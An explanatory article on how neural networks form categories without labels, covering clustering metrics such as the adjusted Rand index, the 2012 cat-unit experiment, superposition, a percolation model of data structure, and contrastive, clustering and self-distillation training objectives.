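# How neural networks form categories without labels, and where learned representations fail

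## What a category learned without labels is, and how it is measured

Representation learning studies how a neural network turns raw data, such as the pixels of a photograph or the characters of a sentence, into a form that later tasks can use. Much of it now works without labels. The network receives millions of photographs without captions, or text that isn't marked with its language. After training, it often places photographs of cats near each other, and does the same with French sentences. People call these groupings categories, by which they sometimes mean that the cats form a clump with a gap around it, and sometimes only that a simple rule can pick the cats out. A simple rule can work even when there is no gap, so it matters which of the two a researcher has measured.

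### Encoders and representations

An encoder is a network, or part of one, that turns an input into a list of numbers of fixed length, called the input's representation or embedding. *Theoretical Foundations of Representation Learning using Unlabeled Data* (Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar, 2025) defines the encoder as a function f from d numbers to k numbers, where k is often much smaller than d. For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. *An Empirical Study into Clustering of Unseen Datasets with Self-Supervised Encoders* (Lowe, Haurum and colleagues, 2024) compares two image encoders, ResNet-50 and ViT-B, which turn such a photograph into 2,048 and 768 numbers respectively.

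Suppose k were only 2. Each photograph would then be a dot on a sheet of paper, with the first number giving its distance to the right and the second its height. After training, the cats might occupy a patch at the lower left, the dogs a patch just above them, and the trucks the far right edge. The axes have no names, and a dot's position means something only in relation to the other dots. With 768 numbers nobody can draw the picture, but distances and straight lines still exist, and the usual measures need nothing else. A cluster is a group of dots that are closer, or better connected, to each other than to the rest. ("Better connected" allows for a long curved group whose two ends lie far apart.)

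### Learning with labels and without them

In supervised learning, a person labels every training example with an answer, and training pushes the network's output towards that answer. Unsupervised learning covers every method that doesn't use such answers, including old statistical techniques like principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the data vary most. Self-supervised learning, the newer branch, makes a task out of the data themselves. For example, the network predicts a hidden word from the words around it, or learns to give similar representations to two copies of one photograph, cropped and recoloured differently. Researchers call these altered copies augmentations.

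In a toy example, Esser and colleagues sampled points from two flat discs that cross in three-dimensional space, with each disc as one class. They trained an encoder to reduce each point's three coordinates to two numbers, using up to 1,000 unlabelled points. They then fitted a linear classifier to the representations of 15 labelled points and tested it on new points. A supervised classifier trained only on the 15 labelled points in the original space was about 70% accurate. With representations from VICReg, a self-supervised method, accuracy rose as the number of unlabelled points grew, but it did not improve with representations from a non-linear version of principal component analysis.

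In one version of that experiment, the augmentation rotated each point within its own disc. This requires knowing which disc the point belongs to, so the augmentation depended on the labels. Esser and colleagues acknowledge that this version is hypothetical. The other version blanked out each coordinate with probability one half, which requires no labels, and still almost separated the two classes.

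In the toy case, as is usual, the encoder learns without labels, and labels are used afterwards to grade the result.

### Grading the result

The most common test is the linear probe. The researcher freezes the encoder, computes representations for a set of labelled images, and fits a linear classifier to them. If the representations were points on a sheet of paper, the classifier would be the straight line that best divides cats from dogs. In more dimensions, the line becomes a flat surface. The score is the probe's accuracy on images that were not used to fit it, because with 2,048 numbers per image and a few hundred labelled images, some flat surface will fit almost any labelling, including a random one.

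Nearest-neighbour classification fits no parameters. It gives a new image the most common label among the k labelled images closest to it, where k might be 1, 20 or 200.

Clustering uses labels less. An algorithm such as k-means is given only the points. It places a chosen number of centres and assigns each point to the nearest, and the researcher then compares the resulting clusters with human classes. A little label information can still leak in, because k-means must be given the number of clusters, and Lowe and colleagues gave it the true number of classes. Comparing clusters with classes also takes some care, since the clusters have no names.

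An algorithm might divide three cats and three dogs into {3 cats, 1 dog} and {2 dogs}. The obvious way to score this is to name each cluster after the species that fits it best and count the animals that match. Here five of the six match, so the accuracy is 5/6, or 0.83. But random clusters of the same sizes would average 0.63. There are 15 ways to choose the two animals in the small cluster. In 6 of them the two share a species and the accuracy is 5/6; in the other 9 it is 3/6.

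The adjusted Rand index, which goes back to Hubert and Arabie (1985), in *Comparing partitions*, builds the correction in. It looks at pairs of animals instead of single ones, which also removes the problem of naming the clusters. Six animals make 15 pairs:

| | Same cluster | Different clusters | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same species | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Different species | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| Total | 7 | 8 | 15 |

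The 4 in the corner counts the pairs that belong together in both groupings: three pairs of cats in the large cluster, and the one pair of dogs in the small one. Warrens and van der Hoef (2022), in *Understanding the Adjusted Rand Index and Other Partition Comparison Indices*, give the number to expect by chance, with the cluster sizes held fixed, as the product of the two totals divided by the number of pairs. Here that is 6 × 7 / 15 = 2.8. The ceiling is the average of the two totals, 6.5, which the count reaches only when the groupings are identical. So

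adjusted Rand index = (4 − 2.8) / (6.5 − 2.8) = 1.2 / 3.7 ≈ 0.32.

An index of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The plain Rand index, which also counts the 6 pairs that both groupings keep apart and doesn't correct for chance, is 10/15, or 0.67. The same clustering therefore scores 0.83, 0.67 or 0.32, depending on the measure. Even the 0.32 is weak evidence with so few animals, because 6 of the 15 possible ways to deal them into groups score the same.

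Adjusted mutual information applies the same correction to a different quantity. The mutual information MI(U, V) of two groupings U and V is the amount by which knowing an animal's cluster reduces the uncertainty about its species. With H for the uncertainty (Shannon entropy) of each grouping and E for the chance expectation, the score is

(MI − E[MI]) / (½(H(U) + H(V)) − E[MI]).

For the six animals, the corrected score is about 0.36, compared with 0.48 without the two chance terms. Vinh, Epps and Bailey (2010) analyzed the properties of this family of measures in *Information Theoretic Measures for Clusterings Comparison*. In *Adjusting for Chance Clustering Comparison Measures*, Romano, Vinh and colleagues (2015) showed why the correction is useful. They repeatedly compared two independent random groupings of 100 objects. The uncorrected scores changed with the number of groups, while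 the corrected scores stayed within a few thousandths of zero.

Romano and colleagues recommend the adjusted Rand index when the true classes are large and equal, and adjusted mutual information when they are uneven and some are small. This is because the adjusted Rand index is based on counting pairs, and the number of pairs in a class grows with the square of its size. In Warrens and van der Hoef's example of 336 bacterial proteins in eight classes, the largest class has 43% of the proteins but 67% of the same-class pairs. A class of two proteins has only one of the 15,202 same-class pairs, so a clustering could get that class completely wrong and the index would hardly change.

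The silhouette score needs no human classes. For each point, let a be its average distance to the other points in its own cluster and b its average distance to the points in the nearest other cluster. The point's score is (b − a) / max(a, b), and the silhouette score is the average of these over all points. For example, a point with a = 1 and b = 4 scores 0.75. Values near 0 mean that the clusters overlap, and negative values suggest that points are in the wrong cluster.

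### What each measure can miss

Cats and dogs could be spread evenly over one round patch of the paper, with all the cats in the left half, all the dogs in the right, and no gap between them. A vertical line would then give a linear probe a perfect score, and nearest-neighbour classification would err only near the boundary. But the patch doesn't contain two separate clusters, so k-means set to find two will cut it at an angle that depends on its starting points. If the cut is horizontal, the adjusted Rand index is about zero. A high probe score therefore shows that information about species is present and easy to read, but not that the network has divided the world into cats and dogs.

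Conversely, points can form tight, distinct clusters even when no straight line separates the categories. If three clusters lie in a row, with cats, then dogs, then cats again, no single straight line puts all the cats on one side and all the dogs on the other.

The two measures also disagree on real encoders, though less severely. Lowe and colleagues took encoders trained only on ImageNet-1k, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and applied them to 26 image datasets. Across encoders and datasets, the rank correlation between nearest-neighbour accuracy and adjusted mutual information was only 0.33 to 0.54 (1 would mean that both measures put the cases in the same order), so a score on one is a rather poor guide to the score on the other.

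The silhouette score has a different weakness, because it measures how compact clusters are but not what their members have in common. In the same study, it mostly rose and fell with adjusted mutual information, especially after the representations were reduced to fewer dimensions. Photographs of house numbers were the exception. Their silhouette scores were ordinary, but their clusters agreed very little with the digit labels, and on inspection followed the colour and lettering of the numbers more than the digit in the centre. The score also penalises long or curved clusters, even when they are well separated.

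A clustering by colour and lettering is wrong when scored against the digit labels, but those are one choice of labels among several. Lowe and colleagues tested the effect of this choice on pictures that each carry two labels, one for the object shown and one for the art form (cartoon, origami, embroidery and so on). Clusters from a ResNet-50 trained with labels agreed better with the object than with the art form, with adjusted mutual information of 34% against 19%. Clusters from DINO, a self-supervised method, agreed better with the art form, at 24% against 18%. A low score against one set of human classes can therefore mean that the encoder has found no structure, or that it has found a different one.

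### The 2012 cat unit

The best-known early claim that a network had found a category by itself came from Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford, in *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning* (2011). They took one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos and, without using labels, trained a nine-layer network with a billion adjustable parameters to reconstruct the images while keeping its internal activity sparse. Training took three days on 1,000 machines, a very large effort at the time.

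The researchers then looked for single units (individual numbers inside the network) that responded to particular things. They tested each unit on labelled pictures at 20 thresholds and kept its best result. The best unit for cat faces classified 74.8% of the test pictures correctly, while always answering "no cat" would have scored 64.8%. The best unit for human faces scored 81.7%.

Ten points above a constant answer is less than the experiment's fame might suggest, and Le and colleagues used labels to choose both the unit and the threshold. Picking the best of many units inflates any score, but they searched the same network's random units in the same way before training and found nothing better than 66.0% for cats. Most of the ten-point gain therefore came from training on unlabelled video. A second control supports this, since removing the training images in which a face detector had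 found a face lowered the best face unit's score from 81.7% to 72.5%. The cat faces in the test came from one collection and the other pictures from ImageNet, so a unit could have gained a little from differences between the collections. However, when the researchers searched for the image that would excite the unit most, the result looked like a cat's face.

A unit with a threshold is a very restricted linear probe because it can use only a single axis. The experiment showed that such a probe could detect cats with accuracy well above chance, but did not test whether the cat images formed a cluster.

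### Features as directions

There is no particular reason why a category should line up with one unit. Most current work looks for features instead: properties of the input that the network represents as directions in the space of representations. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, write the representation h of an input as

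h ≈ a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + a_M v_M,

where each v is the direction of one feature and each a says how strongly that feature is present. If "is in French" is such a feature, translating a sentence into French should shift its dot by roughly the same step whatever the sentence is about. This is a hypothesis, with a good deal of evidence behind it. Part of that evidence is that pushing a representation along such a direction changes what the network does in the expected way.

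A space of d dimensions has room for only d mutually perpendicular directions, and networks seem to need many more features than that. The language model Llama 3 8B, for example, works with 4,096 dimensions but picks its next piece of text from more than 128,000 candidates. In superposition, a network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not all perpendicular. This causes interference, because projecting h onto v_j to read feature j gives a_j plus a contribution from every other active feature whose direction overlaps with v_j.

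Suppose three features, "cat", "dog" and "car", point 120 degrees apart on the sheet of paper, each with length 1. When only "cat" is active, at strength 1, the readings are 1 for cat and −0.5 for each of the others, so ignoring negative readings gives the correct strengths. When "cat" and "dog" are both active at strength 1, each reads only 0.5. The scheme works as long as few features are active at once, which Stevinson and colleagues assume is true of ordinary inputs.

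Superposition makes it hard to see which features a network has, because no unit corresponds to just one of them. A sparse autoencoder is a second network used to separate these features. It takes the first network's representations and learns a large dictionary of directions, often many times more than there are dimensions. It is trained to rebuild each representation as a sum of dictionary entries, with a penalty for using more than a few at a time. Le and colleagues' network was also a sparse autoencoder, but in an older sense, since it worked on pixels rather than on another network's representations.

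An adversarial example is an input altered so slightly that a person would still classify it correctly, while the network does not. Formally, it is x + δ, where x is the original input, the size of the change δ is below a small limit ε, and the classifier gives different answers for x and x + δ. Attackers usually find δ by following the gradient, the direction in which a small change to the input increases the network's error fastest. Stevinson and colleagues argue that interference is one cause of this vulnerability, because an attacker can activate features in combinations that natural inputs never produce.

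## Clusters already present in the data and the percolation model

Unlabelled data can contain categories because data must have some structure to be learnable, and that structure can include gaps between groups of inputs.

### Why learnable data must have structure

Suppose a function assigns a temperature to every point of a square map with sides of length 1, and we know only that nearby points have similar temperatures. Estimating the temperature everywhere to within an error of e takes measurements on a grid with a spacing of roughly e, or about (1/e)² measurements. A cube takes about (1/e)³, and a space of d dimensions about (1/e)^d. For an error of 0.1, that is 100 measurements in two dimensions, 10 billion in ten, and 10¹⁰⁰ in a hundred. Mathematicians call this growth the curse of dimensionality. Neural networks can learn from photographs even though a photograph of 150,528 numbers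 is a point in 150,528 dimensions, where this method would need far too many measurements. *Critical Percolation as a Synthetic Data Model for Interpretability* (Brill and Carlson, 2026) concludes from this that natural data must be highly structured.

The best-known account of that structure is the manifold hypothesis, according to which real inputs lie near a smooth, curved surface with few dimensions inside the space of all possible inputs. For example, photographs of one teapot vary with the camera's angle and distance and the direction of the light, which gives about five dimensions regardless of the number of pixels. Categories would then be regions of the surface, not necessarily with gaps between them.

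Alternatively, the data could form many disconnected clusters. A good representation would then mainly record which cluster an input belongs to, and real gaps would separate the categories.

### The percolation model

*Representation Learning on a Random Lattice* (Brill, 2024) describes a model that can produce either picture. The model comes from percolation theory, the branch of statistical physics that studies clusters of randomly occupied sites on a grid (lattice).

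The percolation model can be pictured on a sheet of squared paper, where each square is one possible input. (The real lattice has d dimensions, one for each number in the input, but the rules are the same.) Each square is coloured with probability p, independently of the others. Coloured squares are inputs that actually occur, and blank squares are inputs that never do, such as images of random static. Two coloured squares belong to the same cluster if a path of neighbouring coloured squares connects them.

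Brill assumes that a realistic task is a collection of separate behaviours, as when a language model continues Python code by one set of rules and a poem by another. Two neighbouring inputs are joined if the same rule gives the right output for both, so a network that has learned the rule from one can apply it to the other. This also explains how categories arise without labels. When a network learns to predict the next word, every input has a right answer, and inputs that follow the same prediction rule form a category even if no one has named it.

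Brill also assumes that the learner has no built-in knowledge of the world. The input format, such as pixels or characters, is then unrelated to how things in the world fall into categories, so he treats the valid inputs as scattered at random over the lattice.

When p is low, the clusters are small and separate. As p rises they merge, and at a critical density p_c a cluster appears that spans the whole lattice. This is a phase transition, an abrupt change in a large system's behaviour as some quantity passes a critical value.

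In high dimensions the critical density is easy to work out, because two paths that set off in different directions almost never meet again, and a cluster therefore branches like a tree. Each site has 2d neighbours. A walker who has just arrived from one of them has 2d − 1 ways to go on, of which p(2d − 1) are open on average. If that average is below 1, every walk ends sooner or later. If it is above 1, some walks go on for ever. So

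p_c = 1/(2d − 1).

In 100 dimensions this is 1/199, or about 0.5%. In 150,528 dimensions it is about three in a million, so valid inputs can be extremely rare and still form one connected whole.

At the critical density, on any lattice of more than six dimensions, the number of clusters with s sites falls off as s^(−5/2). There are therefore about 32 times as many clusters of 10 to 100 sites as clusters of 100 to 1,000, but the smaller clusters contain only about three times as many sites in total. If categories correspond to these clusters, a few categories would have many examples and a great many would have very few.

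The clusters are also fractals of dimension 4. The number of points within a distance r of a given point grows as r⁴, so doubling the distance multiplies the number by 16, even in a space of 100 dimensions. On such a cluster, learning a function to an error of 0.1 should take on the order of 10⁴ examples instead of 10¹⁰⁰. A fractal has a similar structure at every scale. Cutting a connection inside a large cluster splits it into two smaller ones with the same statistical properties, which can be split in the same way. This produces nested categories, such as animals, cats and tabbies.

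These clusters are long, branching chains whose ends can lie far apart, so k-means and the silhouette score would be poor tools for finding them.

### Context, component and surface features

If data have this shape, Brill argues, a network needs three kinds of feature to describe them.

Context features identify the cluster and subcluster an input belongs to. Brill's examples come from the Pythia language models, in which Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found single units that each respond to one context, such as French text, Go code or US patent documents. Each input belongs to only one cluster, so few cluster-level features should be active at a time, which is when superposition works well. The hierarchy of subclusters might also explain feature splitting, in which a larger sparse autoencoder breaks one coarse feature into several finer ones.

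Component features are the coordinates inside a cluster. In a cluster of texts about dates, for example, they represent which day of the week or month of the year a text refers to.

Surface features come from the form of the input rather than its subject. Brill includes memorised phrases, shallow statistical regularities, and the image patterns that some researchers think cause adversarial examples. He expects surface features to be a small minority in large systems.

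How many of each a network should have depends on the density p:

| Density | Shape of the data | Context features | Component features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just below p_c | Many separate clusters | Many | Many |
| Just above p_c | One spanning cluster of low dimension | Few | Few |
| Far above p_c | One cluster that fills the space | None | Many |

Below the threshold, every cluster needs its own label and its own coordinates. Just above it, one cluster contains most of the data, and a few features are enough to map it because its dimension is low. As p rises further, the cluster's dimension increases until it is an ordinary high-dimensional region without distinct parts. The network then has no clusters to separate, but it must represent many directions. The manifold description therefore applies above the threshold, and the separate-cluster description below it.

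Brill calls the table a heuristic summary. He suggests that a low p corresponds to a task made up of many different behaviours, but leaves the precise relation to later work. The table is hard to test at present because there is no way to measure p for a real dataset, so nobody can tell which row applies to it.

### The 2026 experiment

Brill and Carlson used the model to generate artificial datasets whose true hierarchy is known, then looked for that hierarchy inside trained networks.

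The hierarchy comes from joining the points of a cluster one connection at a time, in random order. If four points A, B, C and D lie in a row, and the connection between B and C comes first, then A–B, then C–D, the first step creates a hidden variable shared by B and C, the second a variable shared by A, B and C, and the last a variable shared by all four. Each point also has a variable of its own. Every variable gets a random value from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. A point's target, the number the network has to predict, is the sum of the values of all its variables divided by the square root of how many there are. For B this is the sum of four values divided by 2, and for D the sum of two values divided by √2. Points that stay together far down the hierarchy share most of their variables, so they have similar targets.

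No computer can fill a 100-dimensional lattice with random sites, since even two positions per axis would make about 10³⁰ of them, so Brill and Carlson grew the clusters directly. Each new point founded a new cluster with probability 1/3, and otherwise joined an existing one with a probability proportional to its size, which produces the exponent 5/2. To shape each cluster, they arranged its points in a circle in random order, each starting as its own group. They then repeatedly picked a random point, connected it to a random point in the next group around the circle, and merged the two groups. They prove that this yields a uniformly random tree, which is the form a critical cluster takes in high dimensions. The order of the mergers gives the hierarchy. They then used a random walk along the branches to give each point a position in 100 dimensions.

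The one-cluster dataset has 200,000 points, each with several hundred hidden variables on average. The multi-cluster dataset was made by generating 2 million points and keeping only clusters of at least 500, so that each had enough points for training and testing. According to the formula for cluster sizes, clusters that large should hold only about 6% of the total. The filter must therefore have removed most of the points, including the long tail of rare categories that is one of the model's main predictions.

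The network received a point's 100 coordinates and had to output its target. It was a small one, with three blocks, each of which adds its result to a running list of 256 numbers (512 for the multi-cluster data). Inside a block, the list expands to four times that length before shrinking back. Brill and Carlson compared it with ridge regression, a linear method, and with a nearest-neighbour rule that copies the target of the closest known point:

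| Method | R², one cluster | R², many clusters | Squared error, one cluster | Squared error, many clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.59 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.024 | 0.13 |
| Network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.026 | 0.12 |

R² is the share of the variation in the targets that a method accounts for. The network did far better than the linear method, so the task is not linear. But it only matched the nearest-neighbour rule, which makes no use of hierarchies, so its accuracy doesn't show that the network represents a hierarchy.

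Brill and Carlson therefore fitted a linear probe for every fifth level of the hierarchy, from the top down to level 200, to predict the value of each point's variable at that level from the network's internal activations. They left out variables shared by fewer than 150 points. The probes had consistently lower errors on the activations than on the raw coordinates. Their errors also fell as the variables became more important, where a variable's importance is the number of points that share it divided by the square root of the cluster's size. However, the network's advantage over the raw coordinates was smaller for the most important variables. Brill and Carlson suggest that broad groups are already fairly easy to read from the points' positions, while fine ones take more computation.

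The advantage over raw coordinates may also come partly from giving the probe more numbers to work with. Errors were highest for the 100 raw coordinates, lower for the running list of 256 or 512 numbers, and lowest for the expanded lists of 1,024 or 2,048 inside the blocks. An untrained network of the same size would be the natural control, like the one Le and colleagues used for their cat unit.

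The errors also did not change much from one block to the next, so there is no sign that the network builds the hierarchy step by step. Brill and Carlson describe the probes as correlational and as a proof of concept. Finding out whether the network uses these variables would require changing them inside the network and watching the output.

### How far the model carries over to real data

The experiment was supervised: Brill and Carlson gave the network a target for every point, computed from the same hierarchy they later looked for. The result is evidence that a network's representation can reflect a hierarchy of clusters when both the data and the task contain one. It does not show that training without labels would find the hierarchy, or that photographs and text have this structure.

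Random occupation is a strong assumption, and it is clearly false for raw pixels. A photograph of a cat is still a photograph of a cat after one pixel is made slightly brighter, so almost every neighbour of a valid image is also valid. At the critical density, by contrast, a valid site has on average only about one valid neighbour besides the one it was reached from. Brill responds that the model concerns high-level content and that such regularities belong to an earlier stage of processing. This is reasonable, but it leaves unclear what the sites of the lattice are. The format of the data also reflects human choices about sensors, resolution and what to collect.

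The critical density is also an assumption. Brill and Carlson chose it because the mathematics can be solved there, and because learning may be both useful and efficient there. At other densities, the power law for cluster sizes holds only up to some maximum size. Finding a power law in real data would not confirm this assumption, because many processes produce one. The recipe in the experiment, for example, produces the right cluster sizes without a lattice, using a rule that makes large clusters grow faster.

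Finally, a site in the model is either in a cluster or not, whereas some members of a category are more typical than others, as a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. Brill proposes allowing for this with connections of varying strength.

### Categories built from parts

The percolation model describes a taxonomy, in which a tabby is a kind of cat and a cat is a kind of animal, but not how a cat is made up of ears, paws and a tail. The Random Hierarchy Model, which Cagnetta and colleagues introduced in 2024, describes how parts make up a whole, using an artificial language with randomly drawn rules.

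Korchinski, Favero and Wyart (2026) give a small example in *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens*. The symbol a can expand into 000 or 101, and a symbol one level up, α, can expand into aab or aba. To generate a string, one draws a top-level symbol and expands it level by level, choosing at random among each symbol's m expansions. Two levels of rules with three parts per expansion produce a string of nine digits, and a learner sees only those digits. No two symbols share an expansion, so every legal triple has exactly one parent.

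Here 000 and 101 are synonyms, and the category they form is the hidden symbol a. They differ in two of their three digits, so grouping triples by how many digits they share would not put them together. But the digits around a triple depend on its parent symbol, not on which expansion was drawn, so 000 and 101 occur next to the same neighbours equally often. An algorithm can therefore count the neighbours of each triple, cluster the triples with matching counts, replace each triple with the name of its cluster, and repeat the process on the shorter string. Korchinski and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the grammar, this recovers every hidden level below the top from a number of examples that grows as m³ and hardly depends on the number of levels L. In simulations with five levels, they measured an exponent of 3.1 ± 0.3. Earlier work put the number of examples needed at about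 m^L for learning from labels and m^(L+1) for predicting hidden digits from visible ones.

Unlabelled data cannot reveal which strings share a top symbol, because nothing surrounds a whole string and so there are no neighbours to count. If the label a researcher cares about is the top symbol, some labelled examples are needed. Unlabelled data also reveal nothing about the hidden symbols when every possible triple is legal. The rules still contain hidden symbols, but all strings are equally likely and their parts are uncorrelated, so the symbols cannot be inferred from the strings.

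In *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove that a deep convolutional network can learn the random hierarchy model efficiently from labelled examples. In *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025) study networks that predict the last symbol of a string. They build on their earlier finding that deep networks infer the hierarchy from correlations between the visible symbols, which requires no class labels.

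These networks learn by backpropagation, which carries the error at the output back through all the layers. In *Self-supervised local learning rules learn the hidden hierarchical structure of high-dimensional data*, Delrocq, Zihan and colleagues (2026) asked whether simpler rules that a brain might use could also learn the hierarchy. They report that every rule that sent feedback directly from the output to the earlier layers failed. Rules that gave each layer its own self-supervised task succeeded, and needed no more data than supervised backpropagation.

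One of the rules is a variant of CLAPP, which Illing, Ventura and colleagues (2020) proposed in *Local plasticity rules can learn deep representations using self-supervised contrastive predictions* and applied to images, speech and video. According to Korchinski and colleagues, the variant multiplies each update by +1 or −1, depending on whether two inputs belong to the same top-level class, so it uses information about labels and is not fully self-supervised. The variant could not work without this information, because Delrocq and colleagues used the version of the language in which every combination is legal. The number of examples it needed also grew as m^L, as in supervised learning. Korchinski and colleagues leave open whether the original CLAPP, which has no such signal, could find the hierarchy when some combinations are illegal.

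## Training objectives that group similar examples

The percolation model and the random hierarchy model describe structure that unlabelled data may contain. An encoder's training objective, or loss, partly determines whether the encoder learns that structure. The loss is a number computed from the network's outputs, and training gradually reduces it.

One simple loss measures how badly the network reconstructs its input, as in Le and colleagues' cat experiment. But a network trained this way can discard the information that separates the classes. In an example from Esser and colleagues, two classes of points are centred at −1 and +1 on the horizontal axis, with a horizontal variance of 1 around each centre and a vertical variance of 3. The distance between the centres adds 1 to the horizontal variance, for a total of 2. A linear encoder that can keep only one number per point therefore minimises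 reconstruction error by keeping the vertical coordinate, which contains no information about the class.

Joint embedding methods instead train the encoder to give two related inputs similar representations. The idea goes back to 1993, when Bromley and colleagues used two networks with identical weights to compare signatures by the same person. For photographs, the related inputs are usually two augmented versions of the same image.

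An encoder can meet this requirement perfectly by giving every image the same representation, which is useless. Researchers call this failure collapse, and they use the same word for a milder version in which the representations differ but use only a few of their dimensions. The main families of methods differ in how they prevent it.

### Contrastive learning

Contrastive methods prevent collapse by pushing different images apart. SimCLR, a widely used example from 2020, takes a batch of images at each training step, often 1,024 or more, and makes two augmentations of each. The encoder turns every augmentation into a representation, and a small extra network shrinks this to a shorter list z, for example of 128 numbers. The InfoNCE loss for one augmentation is then

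loss = −log [ exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) / ( exp(sim(z, z⁺)/τ) + Σⱼ exp(sim(z, zⱼ)/τ) ) ],

where z⁺ comes from the other augmentation of the same image and each zⱼ comes from a different image. The similarity, sim, is the cosine of the angle between two lists of numbers, so it runs from −1 (opposite directions) to 1 (the same direction). The temperature τ controls how much differences in similarity count, and a lower temperature magnifies them.

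Suppose τ is 0.5, the two augmentations have a similarity of 0.9, and two other images have similarities of 0.1 and −0.2 to the first. The three exponentials are 6.05, 1.22 and 0.67. The fraction is 6.05/7.94, or 0.76, and the loss is 0.27. If the encoder collapsed, all three similarities would be 1 and the fraction would be 1/3. The loss would rise to 1.10, the same as for guessing at random which of the three candidates comes from the same photograph.

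InfoNCE is a classification loss in which every photograph is its own class. It pushes apart two photographs of cats in the same way as a photograph of a cat and one of a truck.

### Clustering objectives

Clustering methods compare each image with a fixed number of learned cluster vectors instead of with other images. DeepCluster, from 2018, groups the current representations into clusters, trains the network to predict each image's cluster as if it were a label, and repeats both steps. SwAV, from 2020, assigns images to clusters batch by batch during training, and trains the network to predict the cluster assignment of one augmented version of an image from another version of the same image.

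In the notation of Kittler, Atito and Awais (2026), in *Information theoretic underpinning of self-supervised learning by clustering*, the network's probability of putting a representation z in cluster y is

P(y|z) = exp(z·w_y/τ) / Σⱼ exp(z·wⱼ/τ),

where w_y is the vector for cluster y. If Q(y|z) is the target, the loss is

loss = −Σ_y Q(y|z) log P(y|z).

SwAV's network takes an augmented image and outputs K probabilities, one for each cluster. Training can collapse if every image is put in the same cluster, because the targets are then trivial to predict. SwAV prevents this by requiring that all clusters receive about the same number of images. It finds targets that meet this requirement with the Sinkhorn–Knopp algorithm, which alternately rescales the rows and columns of a table of images against clusters until both have the right totals.

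Kittler and colleagues derive a simpler correction, which divides each cluster's probability by that cluster's average over the dataset and then rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose two clusters have averages of 0.9 and 0.1. An image with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 gets 0.8/0.9 = 0.89 and 0.2/0.1 = 2, which rescale to 0.31 and 0.69. Its target is now the second cluster, although the network gave the first a higher probability. An image with probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03 ends up at 0.78 and 0.22 and stays in the first cluster. The correction therefore assigns the underused cluster the images that fit it best.

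Brill's percolation model predicts a few large categories and very many small ones. If the model is right, equal cluster sizes are a questionable target, because a method that requires them would have to split the large categories and merge some of the small ones. Kittler and colleagues list the choice of K, and how to avoid fragmenting or merging concepts, as questions for future work.

### Self-distillation and the DINO line

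In self-distillation, a student network learns to match the output of a teacher network, which is a slowly changing copy of the student. DINO, which Caron and colleagues introduced in 2021, gives the two networks different augmentations of the same image. Each network outputs K probabilities, and the loss is the same as for clustering, with the teacher's output as the target Q. Training directly changes only the student. The teacher's parameters then move a small step towards the student's, which makes them a running average of the student's recent values.

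DINO prevents collapse by adjusting the teacher's output in two ways. Centering subtracts the average output over many images, which stops the teacher from assigning every image to the same cluster. Sharpening uses a low temperature to push each target towards a single cluster. Both are necessary, because centering alone would allow the network to spread every image evenly over all clusters.

SimSiam trains a network on two augmentations of the same image. A small extra network learns to predict the main network's output for one augmentation from its output for the other, and training treats the output being predicted as a fixed target. The method doesn't use clusters or compare different images. In practice, the extra network and the fixed target together prevent collapse, in which the main network gives every image the same output.

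Researchers found these techniques largely by trial and error, and Kittler and colleagues try to derive them from one principle. They start from the Kullback–Leibler divergence between teacher and student, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. The divergence is zero whenever the two agree, including when both have collapsed, so they add a term that rewards equal use of the clusters. Solving for the best teacher gives the division by cluster averages. Two approximations then turn this division into centering:

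Q(y|z) ∝ exp((z − z̄)·w_y/τ),

where z̄ is the average representation.

One of the approximations replaces the sum of exponentials in P with K, which can be far off. With two clusters in opposite directions, a similarity of 0.5 and a temperature of 0.1, the sum is about 148, while K is 2. The error matters less when there are thousands of clusters, most of them unrelated to the image. Kittler and colleagues acknowledge that the approximation is worst for images that clearly belong to one cluster. They suggest this could explain why Amrani and colleagues (2022) found centering slightly worse than the division.

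Their objective also doesn't rule out every form of collapse. If teacher and student both spread every image evenly over all clusters, the divergence is zero and the clusters are used equally, so the objective is at its minimum even though the output contains no information. Sharpening is still needed to exclude this solution. (Kittler and colleagues describe the teacher as having the higher temperature, but they also associate high temperature with all-or-nothing assignments, so they seem to mean that the teacher's assignments are sharper.) The paper contains no experiments. It explains why the clusters stay in use, but not why they would correspond to categories such as cats or trucks.

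According to Kittler and colleagues, DINOv2 extended the approach to hundreds of millions of selected images, and DINOv3 (2025) to networks with billions of parameters. Academic experiments are much smaller but allow closer comparisons. In one, Luthra, Yang and Galanti trained a double-width ResNet-50 with a contrastive loss and no labels on mini-ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 100 classes (*Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning is Approximately Supervised Contrastive Learning*, 2025). A linear probe fitted to 100 labelled images per class then classified 72.9% of the test images correctly. Assigning each image to the class with the nearest average representation gave 69.0%.

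### The augmentation graph

Random guessing among 100 classes would give 1% accuracy, so the contrastive loss must have largely grouped photographs by class, even though it treats each photograph as its own class. Early explanations assumed that two augmentations of a photograph are independent once the class is known. This is unrealistic because two crops of the same cat photograph have far more in common than photographs of two different cats.

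HaoChen, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Guarantees for Self-Supervised Deep Learning with Spectral Contrastive Loss*, dropped that assumption. They consider a graph, or network of linked points, in which each point is a possible augmented image. Two points are linked if one photograph could produce both of them. The weight of the link is

w(x, x′) = average over photographs p of A(x|p) · A(x′|p),

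where A(x|p) is the probability that augmenting p gives x. Two French bulldogs may look very different and have no direct link, but a chain of other bulldogs can connect them, with each neighbouring pair similar enough to share an augmentation. There should be hardly any links between a dog and a cat. A class is then a well-connected part of the graph, much like a cluster on the percolation lattice.

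The graph covers every photograph that could occur, not only those in the training set. Two training photographs almost never produce exactly the same augmented image, so a graph of the training set alone would have almost no links between photographs. The encoder has to generalise from the training set to the larger graph.

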